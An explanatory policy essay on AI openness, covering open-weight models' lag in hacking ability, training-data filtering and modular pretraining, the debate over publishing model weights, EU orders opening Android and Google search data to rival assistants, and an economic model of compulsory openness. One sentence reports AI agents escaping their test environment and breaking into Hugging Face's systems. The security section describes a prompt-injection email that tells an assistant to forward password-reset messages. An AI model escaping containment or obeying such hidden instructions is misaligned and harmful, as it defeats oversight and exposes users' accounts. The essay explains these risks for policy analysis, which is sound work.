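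Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) based its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In July, UK AISI had found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened since July.

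General scores can therefore be a poor guide to a particular danger. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on the general index, but it failed completely at the worst kind of browser attack, which the best closed models often managed. All these estimates also start from a closed model's public launch, but developers may have had equally capable models in private for some time before then.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

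A developer that publishes its weights can still limit what the model learns by filtering the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword filter flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

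The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads) of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps of this training, the models still scored low on tests of dangerous biology, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. Filtering had not harmed the models' unrelated abilities.

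A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it documents. The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

Filtering also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. Filtering may also work less well against hacking. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvements over GLM-5.2 came from later training. If hacking skill comes from later training in programming, deleting documents from the original data may not prevent it.

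A filtered model is also less useful to legitimate biologists. A developer that wanted to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories would have to train a second model without the filter, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, written with Anthropic, proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. The method, called GRAM, directs what a model learns about each dangerous subject into a separate module, a block of weights that the developer can switch off or delete. With four subjects, the developer can make 16 versions from one trained model.

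The researchers tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering the data would have. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* applies the idea to open models. A developer would delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model and could keep the full version for approved users. A model with a module deleted would presumably be vulnerable, like the filtered models, to documents that an attacker supplies. The work is preliminary. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and Kimi K3 is 560 times the size of the largest model tested.

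### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3's announcement on 16 July alarmed investors and led Washington policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The letter Microsoft coordinated appeared eight days later. Nvidia's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the first 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Mistral. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic was still missing from the final list on 2 August, Willison noted.

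Both sides had money at stake. Wider use of open models would increase demand for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals.

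The main disagreement is over whether wide access benefits attackers or defenders more. The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. For example, that summer OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In the same article, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, responds that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

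Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years at best. This is his strongest argument, because a new disease has no equivalent to the fix a software company can send to millions of computers. The Firefox test suggests that even software fixes may be too slow.

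The defenders' argument is stronger for hacking, but it does not require published weights. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview without publishing it. However, Anthropic chose who got access, and a small hospital may not be chosen by any company. OpenAI signed the letter, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

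The signatories also argue that open models are safer because more people can examine them. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders don't see, and depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei doubts that publishing weights necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. But researchers need weights for some safety work, including work at UK AISI. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study them.

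But the letter's comparison with open-source software has limits. When the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix for a flaw, users install it to protect themselves. If someone finds a way to make a published model assist with attacks, the people who want that assistance have no reason to install a fix.

Both sides accept that release cannot be undone. The letter nevertheless calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Waiting for demonstrated harm is dangerous when the harm is irreversible, so on this point his position follows better from what both sides accept.

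### Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander argued for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He is neutral about open weights, valuing them as the only way for users to truly own an AI but doubting that open release will prove sustainable. He thinks governments resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly to the first small one, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that would give no such warning, above all a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to act.

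He thinks criminal hacking would give plenty of warning. It might cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments would ban open models long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism worries him more, but he notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, which would be enough to make governments act.

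Alexander himself raises the main objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so quickly that nobody may attempt an attack while AI would make it only slightly worse. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

Another problem for his argument is that a release cannot be undone. A ban after the first attack would prevent new releases, but every model already published would remain available. Waiting is therefore safe only if none of those models can help anyone do something much worse.

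### Permission and compulsion

Alexander's argument and the July letter both defend a developer's freedom to publish models, but neither supports forcing a developer to publish one it has found dangerous in its own tests.

A developer with such a model can currently publish the weights, sell access without publishing them, or keep the model to itself. A law like Gold's would remove the second option, which Anthropic and OpenAI use for their strongest public models. Under such a law, Z.ai could not have delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, even by two weeks, while selling access. The law would also have to specify whether a restricted release to selected defenders, such as Mythos Preview's, counts as offering a model to the public.

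Mandatory release would also change which models become open. OpenAI published gpt-oss after its tests came out well, and it kept more capable models closed. Because developers choose which models to release voluntarily, the record of those releases probably understates the danger of releasing all models. A mandate would also give developers less reason to look for dangers before launch, because their only option after a bad result would be to give up selling the model.

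A legislature could exempt models that fail a safety test from a mandate to release weights. If developers ran the test themselves, they could use the exemption to protect their profits, so a regulator or an independent evaluator would have to check the results. The law could also let developers comply by releasing a version without the dangerous modules, if methods such as GRAM come to work on full-size models. Interoperability orders carry security risks too, but a regulator can suspend a rival's access to a running service.

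The simplest safeguard is to delay compulsory release. At the current pace, voluntary open releases would probably match a frontier model's hacking skills within about seven months, so compulsory release after a year would add little risk. It would also do little for competition, because both the danger and the commercial value of a compulsory release come mostly from abilities that no other open model yet has.

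## Interoperability orders for AI assistants and search data

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android phones to rival AI assistants. The same day it ordered Google to share data from its search engine with rivals, including chatbots that search the web.

Both decisions apply the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for gatekeepers, companies the Commission has designated as controlling a service that others need to reach users. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies and 23 of their services, including Android and Google Search. Article 6(7) entitles developers to free and effective interoperability with a gatekeeper's operating system. Article 6(11) entitles competing search engines to anonymised search data on fair terms. Google has had to comply with both since March 2024, but neither article lists the exact functions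 or data it covers.

The European Commission can fill this gap through specification proceedings, which it opened for Google in January 2026. According to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), these proceedings end in a binding decision but cannot lead to a fine, because they don't assess whether the company has broken the law. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank in Brussels, supports setting such rules in advance because antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

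### Booking a taxi through a rival assistant

Suppose an Android user in Lyon prefers ChatGPT to Google's assistant, Gemini, and wants a taxi to the restaurant she has booked. Gemini can do the whole job from one spoken request. With ChatGPT, she has to open the app by hand, say where she is going, and then book the taxi herself unless the taxi company has its own arrangement with OpenAI. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (April 2026), Google largely reserves the ability to act in other apps for its own AI.

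Under the order, a user could ask ChatGPT to book a taxi to a restaurant by speaking its wake phrase while her phone was in her bag with its screen off. With her permission, the assistant could find the restaurant's address in her email. If the taxi app offered booking as a ready-made task, the assistant would send it the address and time. Otherwise, it could open the app in a separate virtual window, type the address and press the buttons as a person would, while she used the phone for something else.

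The table lists the functions that Google must open, following the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For five of them, Google may require a rival to obtain a security certificate first.

| Stage | Function | What a rival assistant can do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press of the home button | Appear when the user presses it | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake phrase | Respond to its own phrase at any time | No |
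| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that several apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, based on the screen or location | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Action | Structured integration | Ask an app to carry out a defined task | Yes |
| Action | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would | Yes |
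| Action | System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Use them on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Install them and run them on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

The Commission counts eleven functions. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, counts twelve because it treats integration with Google's own services separately. It also argues that a gap at any one stage would make competition unrealistic. For example, if an assistant understands a request for a taxi but can't press the last button in the taxi app, the user still has to make the booking.

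### The equal-treatment standard

Rivals' access must be as effective as the access Google gives its own services. Google can't charge for it, add unnecessary steps, or reserve it for whichever assistant the user has set as the default. For instance, Google would break the rule if users had to go through settings screens to turn on ChatGPT's wake phrase but not Gemini's. The duty also covers Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google can't pass the work on to them. Whenever Google adds to one of the eleven functions for its own services, it must offer the addition to rivals at the same time.

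Compliance with this standard is hard to check. In its April draft, the Commission told Google to create or open an API through which rivals could register the sound of their wake phrases. The final version requires only that rivals be able to register it. Wolters Kluwer objects that outsiders can test a documented API, whereas a general duty to produce an outcome gives Google more ways to comply and the Commission more to investigate. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission set speed and bandwidth figures for a wireless feature. A Wolters Kluwer article on the April draft found no comparable figures for Android's wake phrases and suggested that AI performance may be harder to specify in numbers.

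One advantage of the looser wording is that Google can't escape the duty by replacing an old interface with a new one. But the Commission also cut back the progress reports that Google must prepare for publication, so rival developers, who have the strongest reason to complain about slow or poor access, will see less of what Google is doing.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and start accepting applications by 1 May. It must release most of the functions with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once. The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027. Even if Google meets every date, Gemini will keep most of its advantage for a year after the decision, a long time in a market where developers replace their models every few months.

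### Security of assistants that act across apps

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a flaw in one app mostly endangers that app's data. An assistant that can read email and operate other apps removes much of that separation. For example, a restaurant's confirmation email could contain hidden text instructing any AI that reads it to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and it may follow the hidden instruction, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to break into the phone, because the assistant already has the user's permission to read her messages and send new ones.

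The order doesn't create this danger, which Gemini also faces, but it increases the number of companies whose assistants have to resist such attacks. Someone with four assistants is only as safe as the least secure one. Android Authority's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026) reports that Google warned of a security catastrophe if outside apps received deep permissions that bypass hardware safeguards. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog, adds that rival assistants might send private data to their own servers, use it to target advertising, or drain the battery.

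The Commission answers first that users consent, since they decide which assistants to install and what each may access. But consent is a weak defence against prompt injection, because the user in Lyon agrees to let ChatGPT read her email without knowing what strangers will send her. The people who write to her haven't agreed to let ChatGPT read their messages. The Commission also points to existing law, including the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

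Certification is a stronger safeguard. Google may limit the five functions to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and system integrity, and it must decide on each application within four weeks. These standards may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of AI that acts for its user. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. These powers contradict Daring Fireball's claim that Google gets no oversight of rival assistants. But the five functions do not include live access to the microphone, camera and screen, so the order relies mainly on consent and general law for some of the most intrusive data.

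Certification also lets Google judge its competitors. Independent bodies will take part, but Wolters Kluwer notes that Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. The five functions include most of what makes an assistant useful. In its decision on Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from interoperability. Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction, and suggests that the Commission probably regards AI agents as riskier than the headphones and watches in the Apple case. That seems a good reason for some screening, but not for letting Google run it.

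EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, had proposed a different arrangement in April. Every developer would get ordinary app-level access, while deep access would depend on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, so Google would not decide who received it. The final order also has two levels of access, but Google runs the upper one.

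### Incentives to build and to use the new access

Other objections concern innovation. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, told the Commission that the draft would regulate Google like a public utility and reduce the incentive to improve Android. Apple, whose operating system is subject to the same article, argued that the draft went beyond how a gatekeeper uses its own functions. The incentive argument has some merit, because a company earns less from a new feature if its rivals receive it the same day. But rivals have little reason to invent services that depend on functions they can't use.

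Daring Fireball says the most likely outcome is that Google builds the new interfaces and no major assistant uses them, because they will exist only on Android in the EU. Google might instead put the assistants on equal terms by removing Gemini's special access in Europe, but Daring Fireball doubts that the decision allows this.

At least one developer, Home Assistant, is keen on the order. It makes open-source software for controlling lights, heating and other household devices, and the Commission consulted its Android developer. In *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026), Home Assistant welcomed equal access to wake phrases, sensors and screen automation. So the order may matter to specialised assistants even if the largest companies ignore it.

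### Search data for rival chatbots

Google has more than 90% of the European search market. When people search for a taxi in Lyon and keep choosing the fourth result, Google learns that this result may deserve a higher place. A small search engine has too few users making the same search to learn much from their choices. Article 6(11) therefore covers ranking, query, click and view data. According to a second page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must share what people typed, which results they saw, where those results appeared on the page and what people did with them. Google keeps its algorithms, its users' account details and their individual search histories.

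A chatbot that answers questions about current events has to search for good pages before it writes an answer, so the Commission counts chatbots with a search function as search engines for this purpose. Google's earlier offer excluded them and removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries from the data. Hardly any competitor accepted it. The Commission wants to stop Google's lead in search from becoming a lead in chatbots as well.

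Recipients may use the data to understand queries, rank pages and decide which sites to index. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers for advertising or systematically copy Google's results. The ban on training could be hard to enforce at a company that develops both a chatbot and the model behind it. Enforcement there will depend largely on whether auditors can trace where the data goes. Each recipient can receive data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days after each search.

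**Anonymisation.** In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified one woman by reading all the searches listed under her number. The first step in the Commission's method is meant to prevent this. Google must remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily tell which searches came from the same person. It must then delete searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses.

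The third step uses k-anonymity, which here requires every record to match at least 1,000 people on location, device type and language. If only 40 people in a village searched in Estonian on tablets, Google would have to give a larger area as their location or leave their searches out. The Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

K-anonymity hides a person among others with the same characteristics, but it doesn't change the words that person typed. Common words, such as an occupation, a small town and an illness, can identify someone in combination. Deleting more searches would reduce that risk but make the data less useful, as Google's earlier offer showed. The Commission therefore adds contractual limits that require recipients to keep the data separate from other datasets and forbid them to pass it on or try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check each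 recipient before it gets the data, again within six months, and every year after that.

**Price.** Google may recover what it costs to share the data, but generally not what the data is worth. Leaving aside a permitted return on the extra capital it needs, each recipient pays two amounts:

- One-off charge = the recipient's own set-up cost + (shared set-up cost ÷ number of initial recipients)
- Yearly charge = the recipient's own running cost + (shared running cost ÷ number of current recipients)

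If preparing the system cost €10 million and ten companies had qualified or begun an audit within the first six months, each would pay €1 million of that cost, as would any company that joined later. The return on capital can't exceed Google's average cost of capital. Google may add a further margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient's own search engine is as large as a gatekeeper's, but never for small and medium-sized firms.

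To receive the search data, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. A start-up that has raised €5 million would therefore have to offer search there for two years without the data before it could qualify. These thresholds protect privacy by limiting the number of recipients, but they also exclude some of the companies that most need the data.

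Google may screen applicants against set criteria and exclude companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. A company that processes the data outside the European Economic Area must give the data equivalent protection there. If Google thinks a recipient endangers public security, it can ask the Commission to grant an exemption. Google must settle its prices and start sharing by January 2027.

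### Google's privacy objection and its appeals

Google says Europeans' searches would reach "unfamiliar companies, without adequate anonymization of the data", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). It adds that the sharing would happen without people's knowledge or consent, and that the order endangers trade secrets and national security.

The dispute is largely about what counts as anonymous data. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, have drafted joint guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact. Under the draft, a company can anonymise data by altering it and adding contractual and organisational limits. The Commission says the alterations remove most of the risk of identifying people, and the contracts reduce the remaining risk to an insignificant level. But a contract binds only the recipient, not someone who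 steals the data. The guidelines were still a draft when the Commission relied on them in July.

The Commission also accepts that the shared data will include some personal information. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to conceal who made the search, but Mbappé's name can stay. Recipients must therefore follow the GDPR when handling information about people who appear in searches. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if new tests show that the anonymisation is failing.

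Google has challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It filed the Android case, T-639/26, on 28 September 2026 and asked the court to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Google says Android is already open to other services, Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported. Under EU law, an appeal doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension, so the deadlines still apply.

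The warning of irreversible harm is more convincing for search data than for Android. Google can close the Android functions again if the court annuls the decision that required it to open them. Recipients of search data can delete their copies if the court annuls the search decision, but nobody can undo a leak that has already happened.

### The DMA review and virtual assistants

Both orders reach AI indirectly, through Google's designated operating system and search engine. In the public consultation for the first review of the DMA, many respondents asked the Commission to cover AI more fully. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that some respondents thought strict enforcement of the existing duties would be enough, others wanted generative AI added to the list of services the law covers, and a smaller group considered any intervention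 premature.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026), published on 28 April, concluded that the Digital Markets Act was fit for purpose after only two years of full application. The Commission left the Act's list of core platform services unchanged. It is still assessing whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category the Act has always included but the Commission has never used.

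The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by providing access to other services or controlling connected devices. An AI that books a taxi fits this definition much better than one that only answers questions from its own model. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it meets financial thresholds and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a company that misses these thresholds after a market investigation.

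A designated company would have six months to comply. It would have to let outside services work with the assistant as effectively as its own services do, let users take their data elsewhere, and get users' consent before combining their personal data across its services. OpenAI benefits from the Android order and has no obligations under it, but if the Commission designated ChatGPT, a rival shopping or travel service could demand access to ChatGPT.

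### The American search case

The United States reached a similar remedy through the courts. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and the Gemini app. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine.

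Google and government enforcers have both appealed in the search monopoly case. Google argues that it won by competing on the merits, which never violates antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the court to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. The two sides are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order. Google complains that the government is demanding more than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

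The American government had to prove that Google broke the law before it could ask for any data, and six years after it sued, the result is still uncertain. The DMA avoids this process. But the process also produced a court's finding of illegal conduct, which gives the remedy a justification that a DMA specification decision neither requires nor provides.

### AI chatbots on WhatsApp

Competition authorities can move faster with a temporary order. Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms so that companies such as OpenAI could no longer offer general-purpose chatbots through the app, though a shop could still use AI to answer its own customers there. Italy's competition authority issued a temporary order against the policy in December 2025, and the Commission opened its own antitrust investigation that month. The DMA's messaging rules were little help because they cover WhatsApp's connections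 with other messaging services, not with chatbots.

Meta then offered to admit rival chatbots for a fee. The Commission found the fee too high for competitors to sustain and on 9 June 2026 ordered Meta to restore free access. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029. Meta had five working days to comply, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), and faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it refuses.

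Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other very large companies a free product that European businesses pay for. The full decision, published in October, restores the terms that applied before the ban, including free service messages, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them. Meta has a point about OpenAI, but free access may matter more to a small chatbot company with no other way to reach as many people.

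### Moving chat histories and memories

A user may stay with an assistant simply because it has stored details about her, such as that she is vegetarian and prefers trains to planes. If she switched, she would have to give the new assistant these details again. Neither of the July decisions lets her transfer them, so she has to rely on more general rights.

The GDPR lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form. This should cover the questions a user types into an AI assistant. In 2017 guidance, EU privacy regulators excluded information that a company infers about someone. A user who told the assistant she was vegetarian can probably take that fact with her, but if the assistant inferred it from her recipe searches, the company could argue that she can't.

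Article 6(9) of the DMA is stronger, because it gives users continuous, real-time access to their data and lets them authorise other companies to receive it. The European Commission reports that more than 40 companies have adopted the portability tools that gatekeepers built under the DMA. But the right applies only to designated services, which did not include Gemini or ChatGPT in April 2026. Designating them as virtual assistants would extend the right to them. Transferring an assistant's memories is technically easy, because it can store them as ordinary sentences that another model can read. People can read them too, and an exported file may describe someone's health, finances and family, which makes it dangerous if it reaches the wrong person.

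### What stays closed

These measures open distribution channels and data but not the models. Rival assistants may use Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on Android phones, as effectively as Google's own services do. But Google had already made it available to outside developers, and using a model doesn't give anyone the right to publish or alter its weights. A company that wants to compete with Gemini still has to train a model, adapt an open one or pay another developer. Google's certification covers whether an assistant is safe to run on a phone, not whether its model has dangerous abilities.

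The Android order could still help the online shop. If the shop let any certified assistant track orders through its app, it could reach customers who don't use Gemini. But the shop's own chatbot would still depend on a model that its developer can change or withdraw.

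## How companies and markets respond to openness requirements

A law can order a company to open a product, but the company usually still decides what to charge, how much to improve the product and whether to build the next one. Suppose the developer that supplies the online shop's model had to publish everything that helps customers adapt it. The shop could adapt the model more easily, but it could also switch to a rival's model more easily, because some of the published tools would work with that model too. If the developer expected to lose the shop next year, it would have less reason to offer a low price this year.

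*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; latest version November 2026) uses a mathematical model and finds that compulsory openness can leave society worse off, though only in narrow conditions. A more ordinary problem, seen with earlier mandates in messaging, browsers, banking and telecoms, is that rivals and users often make little use of the access they receive.

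### A model of fees, openness and switching

The model has two periods and three companies: an incumbent developer, a deployer such as the online shop, and a rival developer that enters in the second period. In the first period, the incumbent is the only supplier and chooses a fee per unit of use, w₁, which can be high (w_H) or low (w_L), and a level of openness, η₁, between zero and a maximum. Openness here means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including documentation, tools, stable interfaces, weights and permissive licence terms. The deployer then chooses how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more. Xu and colleagues choose units so that effort, quality and use are equal.

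In the second period, the deployer either stays or switches to the entrant. Its experience with the incumbent's model makes that model cheaper to keep adapting, and k measures how strongly. The material that the incumbent published makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt. If the deployer earns θ per unit of use and c sets the scale of adaptation costs, its profit is:

- First period: (θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)
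- Second period, if it stays: (θ − w₂)Q₂ − cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Second period, if it switches: (θ − w_E)Q₂ − cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η_E)]

Here w_E and η_E are the entrant's fee and openness. Each line is revenue after the fee minus the cost of adaptation. The incumbent earns w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ if it keeps the deployer and only w₁Q₁ if it doesn't. It plans for both periods, while the deployer considers only its current profit.

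The deployer's best first-period effort is Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c, so it does more when the model is more open or cheaper. In the second period, neither developer has a later rival to fear, so both choose maximum openness. The entrant charges the low fee, and the incumbent has to match it to have any chance. With fees and current openness equal, the deployer stays only if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

In other words, its experience must save it at least as much as the incumbent's published material would save it after a switch. Substituting the formula for Q₁ gives the greatest openness at which the incumbent can keep its customer:

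η₁ = k(θ − w₁) / [2c − k(θ − w₁)]

A low first-period fee raises this limit, because the deployer uses the model more and learns more about it.

The incumbent chooses among three strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee and restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which lets it be much more open while still keeping the deployer.

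Xu and colleagues illustrate this with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. With these values, the incumbent earns the most from Harvest when k is below 0.192, from Defend when k is between 0.192 and 0.237, and from Dominate when k is higher. The table applies their formulas to one value of k in each range. Welfare is the sum of all three companies' profits and the benefit to users.

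| Strategy | k | First fee | First-period openness | First-period adaptation | Second-period adaptation | Incumbent's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 | 7.81 | 154.2 |
| Defend | 0.21 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.69 | 7.63 | 8.05 | 57.9 |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 9.49 | 158.7 |

### The openness trap

If a law sets first-period openness at the maximum of 1.5, nothing changes under Harvest, because the incumbent was already fully open. Under Defend, the fee stays at 2.5 while the model becomes much easier to adapt, so adaptation rises in both periods and welfare more than doubles.

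Under Dominate, by contrast, the incumbent was already almost fully open at k = 0.26, with openness of 1.41, and charged only 0.5. If it kept that fee under the mandate, first-period adaptation would be 5.625, and the deployer's experience would be worth 0.26 × 5.625 = 1.46, just short of the 1.5 the deployer needs to stay. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer at either fee, so it has no reason to charge the low one and raises its fee to 2.5.

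First-period adaptation then falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is more open. In the second period, the deployer switches to the entrant and adapts slightly more than it would have with the incumbent (14.06 versus 13.55). Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, a net loss of about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

The trap is small in their illustration. Welfare falls only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Between 0.237 and 0.257, the incumbent also abandons its low fee, but the second-period gain outweighs the loss. Above 0.267, the incumbent could keep the deployer even at maximum openness, a case the analysis doesn't cover. The largest possible loss is just under 9%, far less than the gain under Defend. On these numbers, a regulator that didn't know k would have little reason to reject a mandate because of the trap.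 But the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for a real AI product.

### When the trap disappears

The result depends most on whether experience with one model helps with another. Xu and colleagues add a second coefficient for the experience that a deployer can reuse after switching models. In their illustration, the trap disappears once this coefficient exceeds about 0.0048, which is less than 2% of the value of k at which the trap occurs. Once it exceeds about 0.018, the incumbent never chooses Dominate.

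Some of a deployer's experience surely carries over to a new model. By running its chatbot, the shop learns which questions customers ask and what a good answer about a late parcel looks like, and it can use that knowledge to test any model. Engineers can also fine-tune more than 100 language models with one set of tools. But instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another, and in a 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that Xu and colleagues cite, respondents said that their investments in prompts and automated workflows made switching more expensive. Still, the trap arises only if almost none of the deployer's experience carries over, which seems unlikely for most products.

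The trap also disappears in versions of the model where the incumbent's published material is at most two-thirds as useful for adapting the entrant's model as the basic version assumes. Extra running costs can remove it too. In a similar example with a high fee of 2.25, a mandate at k = 0.26 lowers welfare if the deployer has no other costs per unit of use, but raises it if the deployer also pays 0.25 per unit for something like computing power.

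The cost of entering the market can strengthen or weaken the case for a mandate. A small entry cost makes the trap larger, because the mandate brings in a rival that has to pay it. If entry is more expensive, the incumbent can restrict openness until entry is unprofitable for any rival, and then charge the high fee in the second period. In the illustration, a mandate that ends this exclusion raises welfare even after subtracting the entrant's costs.

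Several assumptions matter when applying the result to AI policy. Xu and colleagues let the incumbent choose between only two fees, fix the entrant's fee at the lower one, and treat the competing AI models as equally capable. They also leave out research spending, so their analysis can't address the common worry that a developer forced to share will invest less in its next model.

They also assume that the deployer buys access from the model's developer. If a law like Gold's forced a developer to publish its weights under a licence allowing commercial use, other companies could host the same model and undercut any fee increase. The trap is therefore a better argument against requiring a closed developer to publish its tools and documentation than against requiring it to release its weights.

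A subsidy can provoke a similar response. In another part of the analysis, the government pays part of the deployer's fee for each unit of use. For some values of k, the incumbent switches from Dominate to Defend, raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open. A rule that covers only openness or only price leaves the company free to change the other.

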